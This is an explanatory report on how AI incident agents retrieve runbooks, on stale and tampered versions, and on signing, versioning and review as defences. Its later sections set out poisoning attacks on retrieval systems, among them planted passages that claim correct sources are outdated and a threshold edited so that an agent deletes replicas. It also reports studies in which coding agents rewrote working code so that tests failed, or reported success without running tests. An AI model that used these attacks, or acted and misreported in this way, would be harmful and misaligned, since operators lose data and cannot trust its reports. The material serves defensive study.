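# Provenance, signing and human review of runbooks that AI agents retrieve during incidents

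## How a runbook reaches an AI agent during an incident

A runbook is a written procedure for diagnosing and fixing a known kind of problem, such as a full disk or a database copy that has fallen behind. Some companies call it a playbook or a troubleshooting guide. On-call engineers follow runbooks by hand when a production system fails. Companies now also give runbooks to AI systems that investigate the failure and then propose a fix or carry it out. An error in a runbook can therefore cause an error in production, whether a person or an AI system applies the fix.

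Amazon's retail business had a case of this kind in March 2026. Amazon said that one of several outages within a week involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It blamed user error unrelated to AI, and said its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code or AWS, its cloud computing division, and that it had since updated its internal guidance.

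The statement was a reply to the Financial Times and to the coverage that followed. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report, which cited internal briefs and emails about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure hit many customers or systems at once. The documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wanted senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing such a rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing document, and that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting. According to Tom's Hardware, the notes also described safeguards for such tools as "not yet fully established".

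These accounts conflict over how much AI-assisted work contributed to a run of outages. The only account of the outdated wiki is a single sentence from Amazon, which does not identify the outage. The best-known outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon attributed it to a software deployment, so blaming it on an old wiki page goes beyond the evidence. It is also unclear how independent the tool was; Roytburg quotes the sentence with "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool".

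Still, the sentence describes a chain of events in which a page was out of date, a tool drew a conclusion from it, a person acted on that conclusion, and other systems failed to contain the mistake. "User error" refers only to the person's action. An organisation that accepts that label will train its engineers. If it looked at the outdated page instead, it would ask why the page was still there for the tool to find.

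### What an incident agent reads

An incident agent is an AI system that investigates a production incident and proposes or carries out fixes. It usually consists of a large language model, tools for querying measurements and running commands, and access to a knowledge base. The knowledge base is all the documents the agent can search, such as runbooks, wiki pages, past incident reports and vendor documentation. The model may have learned a great deal about databases in general from its training, but resolving an incident depends on details it will not have learned, such as the address of one company's database cluster or which repair that company's engineers try first.

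For *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), Microsoft researchers Roy, Bansal and colleagues spent four weeks with a team that maintains core services of the Azure cloud. They gave an agent one tool for querying the team's databases and another for searching 14 of its knowledge base articles, Microsoft's term for guides on diagnosing and mitigating particular types of incident. The articles also contain sample queries and facts, such as cluster addresses, that engineers typically couldn't find elsewhere.

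In one test incident, a cluster had a setting that no longer matched the central server. The alert was a false alarm if the cluster had no tenants. The agent followed the steps in the article, adapted and ran its sample query, corrected its own mistakes when the database returned errors, and consistently recognised the false alarms. When the problem was real, the agent also had to filter some rows out of a table, but it did this unreliably and engineers had to intervene. It did much worse on incidents whose instructions were spread across several articles. It drew up a plausible plan but completed only one or two diagnostic steps before reaching its limit of 20 iterations, mainly because a sample query was in one article and the cluster address in another.

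Those results come from GPT-4-generation models and don't show what agents can do today, but the reason the agent succeeded on the simple incident still applies. It had no prior knowledge of the system or the query language, and it completed the diagnosis because the article contained the steps. An agent that can follow a correct article this way can presumably follow an incorrect one too.

Commercial products now use the same arrangement. AWS sells an incident agent called DevOps Agent, and Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large systems running). Microsoft urges customers to upload their runbooks so the agent follows the team's own procedures rather than "generic advice".

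### A runbook for a lagging replica

Consider an invented company with a large orders database. It keeps several replicas, copies that continuously repeat every change made on the original, which engineers call the primary. Applications read from the replicas to spare the primary, and a replica can stand in if another machine fails. Replica lag is the time by which a copy trails the primary. The company's runbook for a lagging replica has four steps:

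1. Read the current lag.
2. Restart the replication process.
3. Fail over, that is, move the applications that use this replica to a healthy one.
4. Rebuild if lag exceeds 6 hours: delete the replica and restore it from the backup at a stated storage path.

The first step changes nothing in production, but the last destroys a working, though slow, copy of the data. The company is then one replica short until the rebuild finishes, which can take many hours for a large database.

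Version 14 of this runbook is current. Version 11 still turns up in places, but the backup storage path it gives no longer exists. Somebody has also tampered with a copy, changing "rebuild if lag exceeds 6 hours" to "6 minutes".

The invented runbook is close to real practice. AWS's *DevOps Agent Skills* includes a sample procedure for AWS's managed databases that covers replication lag among other faults. The procedure tells the agent to look for replica lag above 30 seconds, and a separate reference file repeats that threshold. The procedure ends with a summary and a ranked list of recommended repairs. A wrong threshold would therefore produce a wrong diagnosis and perhaps a bad recommendation, whereas the threshold in the invented runbook decides whether the agent deletes something.

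### From source file to executed command

A runbook usually starts as a source file, often in Markdown, a plain text format with simple marks for headings and lists. According to Microsoft, a team can upload the file to Azure SRE Agent, connect a repository that contains it, or register the address of an internal wiki page. Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview* states that uploading a file under an existing name overwrites the previous version. An engineer who uploads version 14 under a new name would therefore leave version 11 in place.

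Indexing software then cuts the file into chunks, passages that a search can find and return separately. The replica runbook might become two chunks, one with steps 1 and 2 and the other with steps 3 and 4. A neural network called an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding vector, a list of numbers, commonly hundreds or thousands, that represents the chunk's meaning. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The index stores each vector with its text and, usually, a reference to the source file.

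Indexing takes time and can fail, so an agent may still find the old text for a while after someone edits the source file. Microsoft shows each source as indexed, pending or not indexed, and provides a timestamp that engineers can use to confirm that the agent has the latest version.

Then something breaks. An investigation can begin with a ticket, an automatic message from a monitoring tool or a manual request, and AWS lists all of these as triggers for its agent. Suppose the alert reports that a replica of the orders database is 40 minutes behind. The agent writes a search query from the alert, perhaps "orders database replica lag 40 minutes", and the embedding model turns that query into a vector as well. The search compares the query vector q with each chunk vector c. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

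(q · c) / (|q| |c|),

which approaches 1 as the two vectors point the same way. The chunks with the highest values go back to the agent. Search software may combine this score with keyword matching, or return a fixed number of results; one search command in Microsoft's preview uses the top five.

The formula has no term for author, date or approval. Versions 11 and 14 may differ by a single path, so their vectors will be very close and either one could rank first. The same is true of a chunk with "minutes" in place of "hours". A search system can filter its results by version or approval status, but only if somebody recorded those facts and the index kept them.

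Retrieval means this search and the next step, in which the software places the chosen passages in the model's prompt. The prompt combines them with the alert, the measurements and the agent's standing instructions in one long text. The passages need not all come from runbooks. In Microsoft's preview, a single search tool covers uploaded documents, synchronised documentation, short notes that team members save by typing a command in chat, and "session insights", which the agent generates from its own past investigations whether or not anyone reviews them. Microsoft's *Tutorial* shows engineers how to have the agent turn an investigation into a runbook and save it. A procedure that three people approved may therefore appear in the prompt next to a note that someone typed during an outage.

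Some products retrieve a whole procedure instead of fragments. The AWS agent chooses a runbook by its title and description, according to AWS's *DevOps Agent Runbooks*. AWS has since converted these runbooks into "skills", folders of instructions with a short description at the top, and warns that a vague description can cause the agent to skip a skill even if its instructions are good. The agent could therefore choose an old version of the replica runbook over the current one because the old one has a better description. Where the agent also searches a company wiki, AWS notes that the search tool returns only a fragment and that the agent needs a second tool to read the full page. In the Microsoft trial, Roy and colleagues skipped the vector search whenever an incident already had an article attached, which makes the link between alert and article as important as the article.

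The model reads the runbook text in its prompt and proposes an action. At a lag of 40 minutes, version 14 calls for restarting replication and perhaps failing over, since the threshold for rebuilding is 6 hours away. The tampered copy sets that threshold well below 40 minutes, so an agent that follows it will propose deleting the replica if a restart does not help quickly.

Approval comes next. In Azure SRE Agent's default Review mode, the agent asks a person to approve or deny each change to infrastructure. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change immediately and reports afterwards. How much freedom to allow the agent depends on what the step could destroy. Reading the lag needs no approval in either mode. To execute a step, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft, subject to permissions and to approval for commands that write.

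The value of an approval depends on what the approver compares the command with. Microsoft's agent lists the document it used under "Sources", which helps an engineer who opens that document and knows it well. An engineer woken at three in the morning may open it, find the line about 6 minutes, and approve. But the agent took the command from that page, so a match doesn't show that the command is correct. According to Amazon, a person also stood between the AI tool's advice and production.

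### Stale text and planted text

The replica runbook can fail in two ways, and they call for different defences.

Version 11 is stale. Its author was honest, its reviewers may have been careful, and every line was true when they approved it. Then the company moved its backups and the page stayed the same. Documentation often goes out of date this way. If the lag does reach 7 hours and the agent retrieves version 11, it will delete the replica as instructed, look for the backup at the old path, and find nothing. The company will have lost a replica during an incident, and the agent will have no valid instructions for restoring it.

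Someone with edit access or a stolen account made the planted edit to cause damage. No reviewer approved it, and no change in production made it wrong. Replicas can fall several minutes behind for harmless reasons, such as a large batch job, and heavy load tends to slow several at once. An agent with this page and enough freedom might delete the lagging replicas one after another, pushing more traffic onto the remaining machines each time. Poisoning is security researchers' term for placing content in a knowledge base so that an AI system retrieves it and is misled. An attacker can also do this by adding a new page, worded to match likely queries, and leaving the real runbook alone.

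To an agent, both texts look like the genuine runbook. They have its title, layout and commands, and they come from the knowledge base that the company told the agent to trust over general advice. Most of their content is correct, and steps 1 to 3 of either text will work as described, so early success gives the agent no reason to doubt step 4. A capable model might notice that 6 minutes is a strange threshold for deleting a database copy, and might ask about it. It is much less likely to notice a dead storage path, because a path that no longer exists looks the same as a working one until somebody tries it.

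People have the same difficulty, but an engineer who has worked with the database for years may remember that the backups moved, or who usually edits the page. The agent has only what is in its prompt. A timestamp could help the agent avoid version 11, but it would favor the planted edit, which is the newest text. Operators may also discover a problem too late for the current incident. AWS notes that when an operator switches an AWS skill to inactive, new investigations no longer load it, but investigations already in progress continue to use it.

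### Hashes, signatures and the other controls

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that can reveal tampering. It is computed by a public formula such as SHA-256, which produces 256 bits whatever the file's length. If a single byte changes, the hash changes too, so anyone who holds the hash of the approved version 14 can detect the switch from "hours" to "minutes", as long as the attacker cannot also replace the stored hash.

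A digital signature deals with that weakness. The signer computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. A valid signature is not evidence that the procedure works or that it is current. If the company signed version 11 when that version was current, the signature is still valid today.

A signature check would therefore stop the planted edit but let the stale page through, while a rule that always prefers the newest text would do the reverse. This is why organisations combine several controls, each checking something different about the page or the action that follows from it.

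| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Versioning | Which text is this, who changed it, and what did they change? |
| Human review | Did a competent person judge this procedure correct and safe? |
| Risk rating | How much human approval does this step need before it runs? |
| Signing | Did the holder of a trusted key sign exactly these bytes? |
| Index checks | Does the passage in the prompt come from the current approved version? |
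| Action checks | Does the proposed command match a step that the approved runbook allows? |

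## Version history and out-of-date runbooks

Version 11 of the replica runbook became wrong when the company moved its backups, although nobody had edited the page. Runbooks describe systems that other people keep changing, and those people often don't know which runbooks mention their systems.

### How a correct runbook becomes wrong

Several ordinary changes could break the replica runbook. If a team renames the replication service, the restart command in step 2 no longer matches anything. Engineers might retire a backup tool that step 4 still names. A new release of the database software could change a default so that replicas restart replication by themselves, and a manual restart would then interrupt a recovery already under way. If a security team withdraws the on-call account's permission to read backups but leaves its permission to delete replicas, step 4 will delete the replica and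 then fail when it tries to read the backup.

An old name or a retired tool usually causes an error as soon as somebody uses it. The permission change also causes an error, but too late, and the changed default causes none because every command in the runbook still runs.

David, in *The Runbook Is Already Lying to you*, gives one practitioner's account, without data, of an engineer who opens a runbook at 2 a.m. and finds a load balancer that was renamed eight months earlier, a wrong storage path and an archived chat channel. Researchers have measured this decay mostly in software documentation. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023), in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, report that more than a quarter of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub had documentation that named code the project no longer contained. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*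 (2022) reports that most of the over 3,000 projects it covers had such a reference at some point in their history. Both counts include only references to code that no longer exists, so they exclude other errors, such as an outdated default value.

*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) studies "skills", the folders of instructions that AWS and others now give to agents. Researchers at ByteDance and two Beijing universities wrote skills for 57 software projects and compared them with 105 later releases. Every release made part of the skills obsolete, with a median of 92 lines, and nothing in the skills showed that those lines were out of date. The researchers selected those releases, so the result doesn't mean that every software update breaks its documentation.

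The best figures on runbooks themselves are older. In *AutoTSG*, Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022) sorted 428 comments that Microsoft engineers had left on the company's troubleshooting guides. Only 6.5% of the comments were about out-of-date guides, but another 13.3% were about broken links and 11.2% about incorrect content, and age may have caused many of those faults too. The most common complaint, at 32.2%, was missing information. *StepFly* (2025), a study of automating such guides, found that unclear or imprecise instructions were the largest group of defects, at 37.4%. Keeping runbooks current would therefore fix only some of their defects.

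### What version control adds

A version control system such as Git stores every saved state of a file, with its author and time, and gives each state a unique identifier. An agent can then report that it followed version 14, and an engineer who investigates a month later can read that text even if the file has changed since. The engineer can also compare versions line by line. A comparison of versions 11 and 14 would show the change to the storage path, and the planted edit would appear as one changed word. If an edit turns out to be bad, a single command restores the earlier text.

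*ContextNest* (2026) is a specification for document stores, and its first author works for the company that develops its reference software. It supports two kinds of address. One always leads to the latest published version of a document, and the other leads to the version in a numbered snapshot of the whole store. A link from one runbook to another would normally use the latest version, but someone reconstructing what an agent read needs the snapshot address.

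Restoring an earlier version of a runbook changes only its text. An engineer who restores version 11 gets the old storage path back, but the backups stay where they are. If the company reversed its storage migration, version 11 would have the right path, even though version 14 is newer. The correct version depends on the state of the systems, which the file's history doesn't record.

The newest version of a runbook can still be out of date. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three outdated lines in the instruction files that software projects keep for coding agents, AI systems that write and test code. The lines remained through 2, 13 and 4 later edits of their files, each of which gave the file a new modification date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also makes the point that frequent changes to a file do not make it correct.

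Even attentive maintainers take time to notice out-of-date instructions. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that a project at the database company Supabase kept an instruction to use an old version of a software library in its agent instruction file for 13 days after moving to the new version. In the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed stayed in a file for 24 days.

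### How old text survives in the index

An edit can take most of a day to reach the index. If indexing runs every night at 2 a.m. and an engineer fixes the storage path at 10 a.m., agents will retrieve the old path for another 16 hours. *Managing Periodically Updated Data in Relational Databases* discusses how closely a copy matches its original, which depends on how fast the original changes and how often the two synchronise. The delay matters most just after an incident, when an engineer has corrected the runbook and the same fault may return that evening.

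Copies of a runbook outlast the version they were made from. Suppose the payments team pasted version 11 into its own wiki two years ago to add notes. The original file's history doesn't record that copy, and later updates don't change it. An index that covers both places will contain both the original and the copy.

Past incident reports are harder to deal with because they should not be edited. A report from last year may truthfully state that an engineer rebuilt the replica from the old path and that this worked. But that statement looks like a tested procedure to an agent searching for a way to rebuild a replica. The index can label these reports as history, and the agent's software can require a current runbook for any command that changes production.

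Because two versions of a page get almost the same relevance score, a search often returns both. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this with 10,000 questions about facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. A keyword search returned a current document among its first five results for 87% of the questions, and an outdated one for 88%. Giving newer documents extra weight reduced the outdated figure to about 50%, but it also pushed out some current documents, reducing their figure to 70%.

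*ContextNest* reports a small test on documents closer to runbooks. The test added archived versions of six documents, including three runbooks, to a search index and asked 30 questions on which the old and current versions disagreed. For one question, the search returned the archived document and the model confidently gave the superseded answer. Overall, though, the archived versions did not lower the pass rate, which was 93% with them in the index and 90% without them, a difference of one question. Selecting current documents by their labels gave 97%. With only 30 questions on synthetic documents, the test shows that retrieving an archived document can lead to an outdated answer, but not how often this happens.

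### What models do with old passages

If the prompt contains both the current and the outdated version of a runbook, the model may answer from the outdated one. Ouyang and colleagues scored each correct answer 1, each abstention 0 and each wrong answer −1. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored about 88% when its prompt held one current passage and several irrelevant ones, but 73% with one current and one outdated passage. The order of the two passages had a large effect, which differed between models. Llama scored 84% with the newest passage first and 61% with the oldest first, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8% with the newest first and 62% with the oldest first. Operators therefore can't assume that an order that works for one model will work for another.

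Those models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official advice in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document, then added one outdated document. When the prompt merely contained the document, a Qwen model abandoned 37% of its correct answers and a Llama model 30%. An instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 75% and 66%. Models abandoned the fewest correct answers on software questions, 17% to 35% with that instruction. GPT-5.5 has greater general ability but still abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

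The problem is worse in incident work than the software figures suggest, for two reasons. First, companies want agents to put the team's own procedures above general advice, as Microsoft recommends, and an instruction to do so resembles the one that doubled the error rate. Second, the models in this experiment could give the right answer beforehand, but no model can learn from its training where one company keeps its backups, so it has nothing to check version 11 against.

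An agent can check the live system, but it may not give much weight to what it finds. Xu and Wu built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

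Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agent's software presents the two texts. It presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions priority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them. Adding one sentence, which told the agent to follow existing code over conflicting documentation, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

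An incident agent can't use that instruction unchanged. Existing code deserves priority in a coding project because it usually works, but during an incident the live system is broken. If the runbook lists one primary and the replica is copying from another, either the page is stale or the replica is using the wrong source, which is causing the lag. A safer instruction would have the agent stop when the two disagree and report both values before it changes anything.

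### Metadata that makes staleness visible

Ahmed and colleagues also tested what helps a model recognise outdated text. They took 50 outdated passages and changed only the date of the question, so that each passage was valid on one date and obsolete on the other. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. If the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

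So a modification date at the top of a runbook is weak protection. The page needs explicit statements about where and until when it applies, and the indexing software has to attach them to every chunk. For version 14 they might read as follows:

| Field | Example for the replica runbook | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Orders database team | Receives fault reports and does the reviews |
| Systems and versions covered | Orders database cluster; database release 16; backup tool release 3 | The agent compares these with what is running |
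| Last tested | 1 September 2026, steps 1 to 4, on a spare replica | Shows when the procedure last worked |
| Expires | 30 November 2026 | After this date the agent needs a person to confirm the procedure |
| Supersedes | Version 13 and all earlier versions | Search software removes the old text |
| Superseded by | None, as of 1 September 2026 | Leads a reader of an old copy to the new one |

The test date should be accompanied by a list of the steps tested. Engineers often restart replication but rarely rebuild replicas, so "tested in September" may cover only the restart. David recommends a similar last-validated date, along with the alerts and services the runbook applies to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds the document's purpose and a condition for deleting it, which would help with the payments team's forgotten copy.

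Incorrect metadata can also cause models to miss outdated documents. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of them outdated. With a correct record of which standards had been replaced, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted 24 replacements from the record, so it listed those old standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations when it had only the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, but just one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

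Changing the entry to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the three larger models, but it also brought back false alarms. An empty "superseded by" field can therefore do more harm than no field at all, which is why the example above adds a date to "None". Wrong dates can also do harm. A search method that Ahmed and colleagues built to favour recent documents cut errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points with accurate dates, but could favour the outdated document when the dates were wrong. An expiry date also depends on software that refuses expired pages, which calls for signed metadata.

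### How often to review a runbook

A simple model shows what a review schedule can achieve. Suppose breaking changes hit a runbook at random, at a constant average rate of r per day, and a review every T days finds and repairs every fault. The probability that no breaking change has happened in the t days since the last review is e^(−rt), so the probability that the runbook is stale is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaging this from t = 0 to t = T gives the share of time during which the runbook is stale:

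1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

With one breaking change per 300 days on average, an invented but plausible rate, the results are:

| Days between reviews | Average stale share |
|---|---|
| 30 | 5% |
| 90 | 14% |
| 180 | 25% |
| 365 | 42% |

A company with 200 such runbooks and a review every 180 days would have about 50 stale ones on an average day. For short intervals, the formula is close to rT/2, so halving the interval nearly halves the share of stale runbooks but doubles the time spent on reviews.

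The assumption that changes occur randomly at a steady rate, known as a Poisson process, comes from research on how search engines keep their copies of web pages fresh. *Online Learning for Active Cache Synchronization* (2020) describes it as the usual assumption in that field. *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) also models refreshes as happening at random times, which suits a team that reviews its runbooks whenever somebody is free. The stale share is then r/(r + p), where p is the average number of reviews per day. With an average of one review every 180 days, the stale share is 37.5%, compared with 25% for the same number of reviews at regular intervals.

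Most of the other assumptions are optimistic. A search engine replaces its old copy completely, but an engineer reading a runbook at a desk can easily miss a dead path. The model also treats incidents as unrelated to changes. A storage migration may break the runbook and cause the replica to lag in the same week, so an agent would retrieve stale runbooks more often than the average suggests. However, the formula is pessimistic in counting a runbook as stale after any breaking change, even one that affects a step the agent won't need.

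Reviewing runbooks on a fixed schedule wastes effort on pages where nothing has changed and reaches the others late. The alternative is to review a runbook whenever a relevant system changes. Tan and colleagues built a tool that searches a project's documentation for names that no longer exist in the code each time a developer proposes a code change. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which outdated specifications misled coding agents at least twice. The project's developers keep a map from parts of the code to the documents that describe them, and a script warns the agent if code has changed without an update to its document.

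Suppose such triggers catch four out of five breaking changes and the owner fixes each of those within two days. Scheduled reviews then have to catch only one breaking change every 1,500 days. With a review every 90 days, the stale share falls from 14% to between 3% and 4%.

Catching four out of five is hard. The storage team that moved the backups may work in a different repository, whose map has no entry for the replica runbook. A vendor can change a default without anyone at the company making a commit. Even when someone knows what changed, it is difficult to work out which lines are affected. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, six leading AI agents received the complete list of code changes in each release and had to remove the obsolete lines. They scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and needless edits, so edits that an agent suggests still need a reviewer.

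Rehearsing a runbook exposes faults that nobody knew to look for. An engineer follows version 14 literally to restore a spare replica from the stated path, using the same account that the incident agent would use. A dead path, a retired tool or a missing permission stops the rehearsal at the same step where it would have stopped the real repair. Shetty and colleagues recommend testing and maintaining troubleshooting guides like source code, though they note that this is difficult when the guides are in free text.

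A full rebuild can take many hours, so a company might rehearse it every quarter and have a script confirm every night that the backup path exists. Neither check would reveal the planted edit to the runbook's threshold, because a rebuild works equally well whether the threshold is 6 hours or 6 minutes. Only someone who understands the database can judge which is right.

### Is a stale runbook worse than none?

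An article published by CNCF (the foundation that hosts Kubernetes) about a meeting of senior reliability engineers calls stale runbooks "arguably worse than none, because they invite confident, wrong action". The article gives no data to support this claim, but several experiments are relevant to it.

For factual questions, outdated text can be worse than none. The models that Ouyang and colleagues tested gave harmful answers more often when a search returned only outdated text than when it returned nothing useful, because with nothing useful they tended to admit that they didn't know. For coding conventions, a bad written standard can also be worse than none. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), whose results Mehtiyev and colleagues summarise, agents chose the better implementation in every scored decision when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no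 standard, and in none when the standard prescribed the worse practice.

Mehtiyev and colleagues made the most direct comparison and got a milder result. They gave two Claude models 22 bugs to fix, with an instruction that was stale, corrected or missing, for a total of 732 runs. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions. With a stale test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically needed 7.8 tool calls, the same as with no command, compared with 5.8 with the correct one. This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

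The agents recovered because the old test folder no longer existed and a failed test run does no damage. But in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests, and the software still reported success. Across both models, 133 runs used an outdated path. The agents mentioned the mismatch in their final report in 21 of those runs, and none corrected the instruction file. An incident agent that behaved this way would work around a stale runbook and leave it uncorrected for the next incident.

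Having no runbook can also slow repairs. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites gaps in operational knowledge as a leading cause of slow repairs. At Microsoft, Shetty and colleagues found that serious incidents took about 13 hours to mitigate when engineers had opened a guide and about 19 hours when they had not, even though many guides had faults. This correlation doesn't establish that the guides saved time, since teams tend to write guides for problems they already understand. Shetty and colleagues claim the same pattern for the most severe incidents, but the figures they print, 36 hours with a guide and 2 without, show the opposite.

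Whether to keep a doubtful page depends on how much time it wastes when it is wrong. Let s be the probability that a step is stale, B the time it saves when it is right, and L the time it wastes when it is wrong, both compared with having no runbook. The step does more harm than good on average if sL is greater than (1 − s)B. If 25% of steps are stale, that happens when a wrong step wastes more than three times as much time as a right one saves, and if 14% are stale, about six times as much.

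An outdated command for reading the lag produces an error and wastes a minute, so it is worth keeping even if it is often wrong. Step 4 in version 11 saves an engineer perhaps half an hour of looking up the restore procedure, but if the path is no longer valid, running the step loses a replica and wastes many hours. An operator who suspects the page is old should therefore block step 4 until someone has tested the path, and leave the first three steps available.

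## How planted instructions are retrieved and followed

A stale runbook misleads an agent by accident. To do so deliberately, an attacker needs a passage that the search ranks high enough to place in the prompt and that changes what the model does. A page stuffed with database terms might rank first for every query about replicas without affecting the model's actions, while a dangerous instruction on a page about office printers would never reach an agent investigating a database.

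Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems place search results in a model's prompt. Their attacker could add a few texts to a RAG system's document collection but could not read the collection or query the model. In the simpler version of the attack, each planted text repeated the target question, to make the text as similar to the question as possible, and then gave a short passage by GPT-4 that stated a false answer as fact.

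The researchers chose 100 factual questions and planted five texts for each among about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, the search passed the five most similar passages to the model. PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, answered 70% of the questions correctly before the attack. After the attack, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 each gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions.

Attacks that met only one condition mostly failed. The search always returned texts that merely repeated the question, but these attacks succeeded 3% of the time. It never returned texts optimised only to steer the model, and those attacks succeeded 2% of the time. When the false passages were used without the question in front, the search returned about half of them, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. On a second set of questions, this attack succeeded every time because the passages already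 resembled the questions closely enough. A planted page about replica lag would also resemble an alert about replica lag without any special effort.

The 97% figure comes from a test that favored the attacker, because the five planted texts usually filled all five search results included in the prompt. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the method works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the results. Its own attack uses a single text, which claims that the sources giving the correct answer are out of date.

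### Newer models and agents

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tried the single-text attack with 921 questions on four systems that used GPT-5-mini to answer from search results. The first searched once and answered. The second, an agent, could search repeatedly and open individual documents. The third gave each document to a separate copy of the model, and the copies then debated. The fourth, a recursive language model, wrote code to sort through roughly 2,600 passages. Korn also planted false passages without the claim about outdated sources. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when the planted text reached the model, counting only questions that the system had answered correctly without it.

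| System | Plain false passage | Passage calling other sources outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The debating system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when nobody had planted anything, so its figures are hard to compare with the others. The recursive system may have done best because it reasons better about conflicts, or because it saw thousands of accurate passages alongside one false one. Korn's experiment could not separate these explanations.

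An attack's success rate is roughly the probability that the search returns the planted text multiplied by the probability that the model then follows it. For the plain passage and the single search, counting all questions, that is 61.5% × 52.1%, or 32%, close to the 32.8% that Korn measured. The more elaborate passage raised both probabilities. The search returned it nearly every time, but in three of the four systems most of its advantage came from the model following it more often once it was retrieved.

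That effect is a problem for runbooks because legitimate ones also describe other documents as outdated. For example, version 14 of the replica runbook supersedes version 13, and an agent should accept that, but a planted page can include the same claim in its text. Software should therefore read such claims only from metadata that the page's text cannot change.

The agent also rarely mentioned that its sources disagreed, so an engineer reading a summary from such an agent would seldom learn of the conflict. Korn's automatic grader counted 14.9% of the agent's replies under attack as both giving the right answer and pointing out the contradiction, but a check against human labels suggests the true share is about half that.

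Researchers still use the same analysis. *ToxicRAG* (2026) plants one document per question and also requires both that the document be retrieved and that the model adopt it. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) uses PoisonedRAG as its main point of comparison.

### Editing a runbook instead of adding one

All these attacks add text and leave the correct passages in place, whereas someone who edits the replica runbook removes the correct line. The page already ranks high for replica alerts, so the edit meets the retrieval condition. The company has told the agent to follow its runbooks, which helps meet the generation condition.

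Searching again won't help the agent much, because no other document is likely to give the right threshold. Korn's agent could look for a second source in Wikipedia, but in the invented company the only source that contradicts the edited runbook might be the payments team's forgotten copy of version 11, which still gives the threshold as 6 hours, although its storage path no longer works. The experiments may therefore underestimate the danger of an edited runbook.

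In another respect they may exaggerate it, because they count wrong answers to factual questions. A model that repeats a false fact might still not follow an instruction to delete a database copy.

### Who can write to the knowledge base

*TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that an attacker needs access only to the document collection, not the model, to plant a passage. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The ATLAS entry *RAG Poisoning* describes placing manipulated documents where a system will index them. Attackers can find those places from public documentation or by questioning the system, according to MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*.

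OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers the problem in several entries. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports the 2026 ranking for applications built on language models. Data and model poisoning is fifth, and ninth is weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which can let attackers poison search results. A separate OWASP list for AI agents includes "Memory & Context Poisoning". According to Snyk's *Memory and context poisoning*, this covers both retrieved documents and the notes an agent keeps for itself. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* names insiders, prompts, data seeding and unverified providers as sources of poisoned data.

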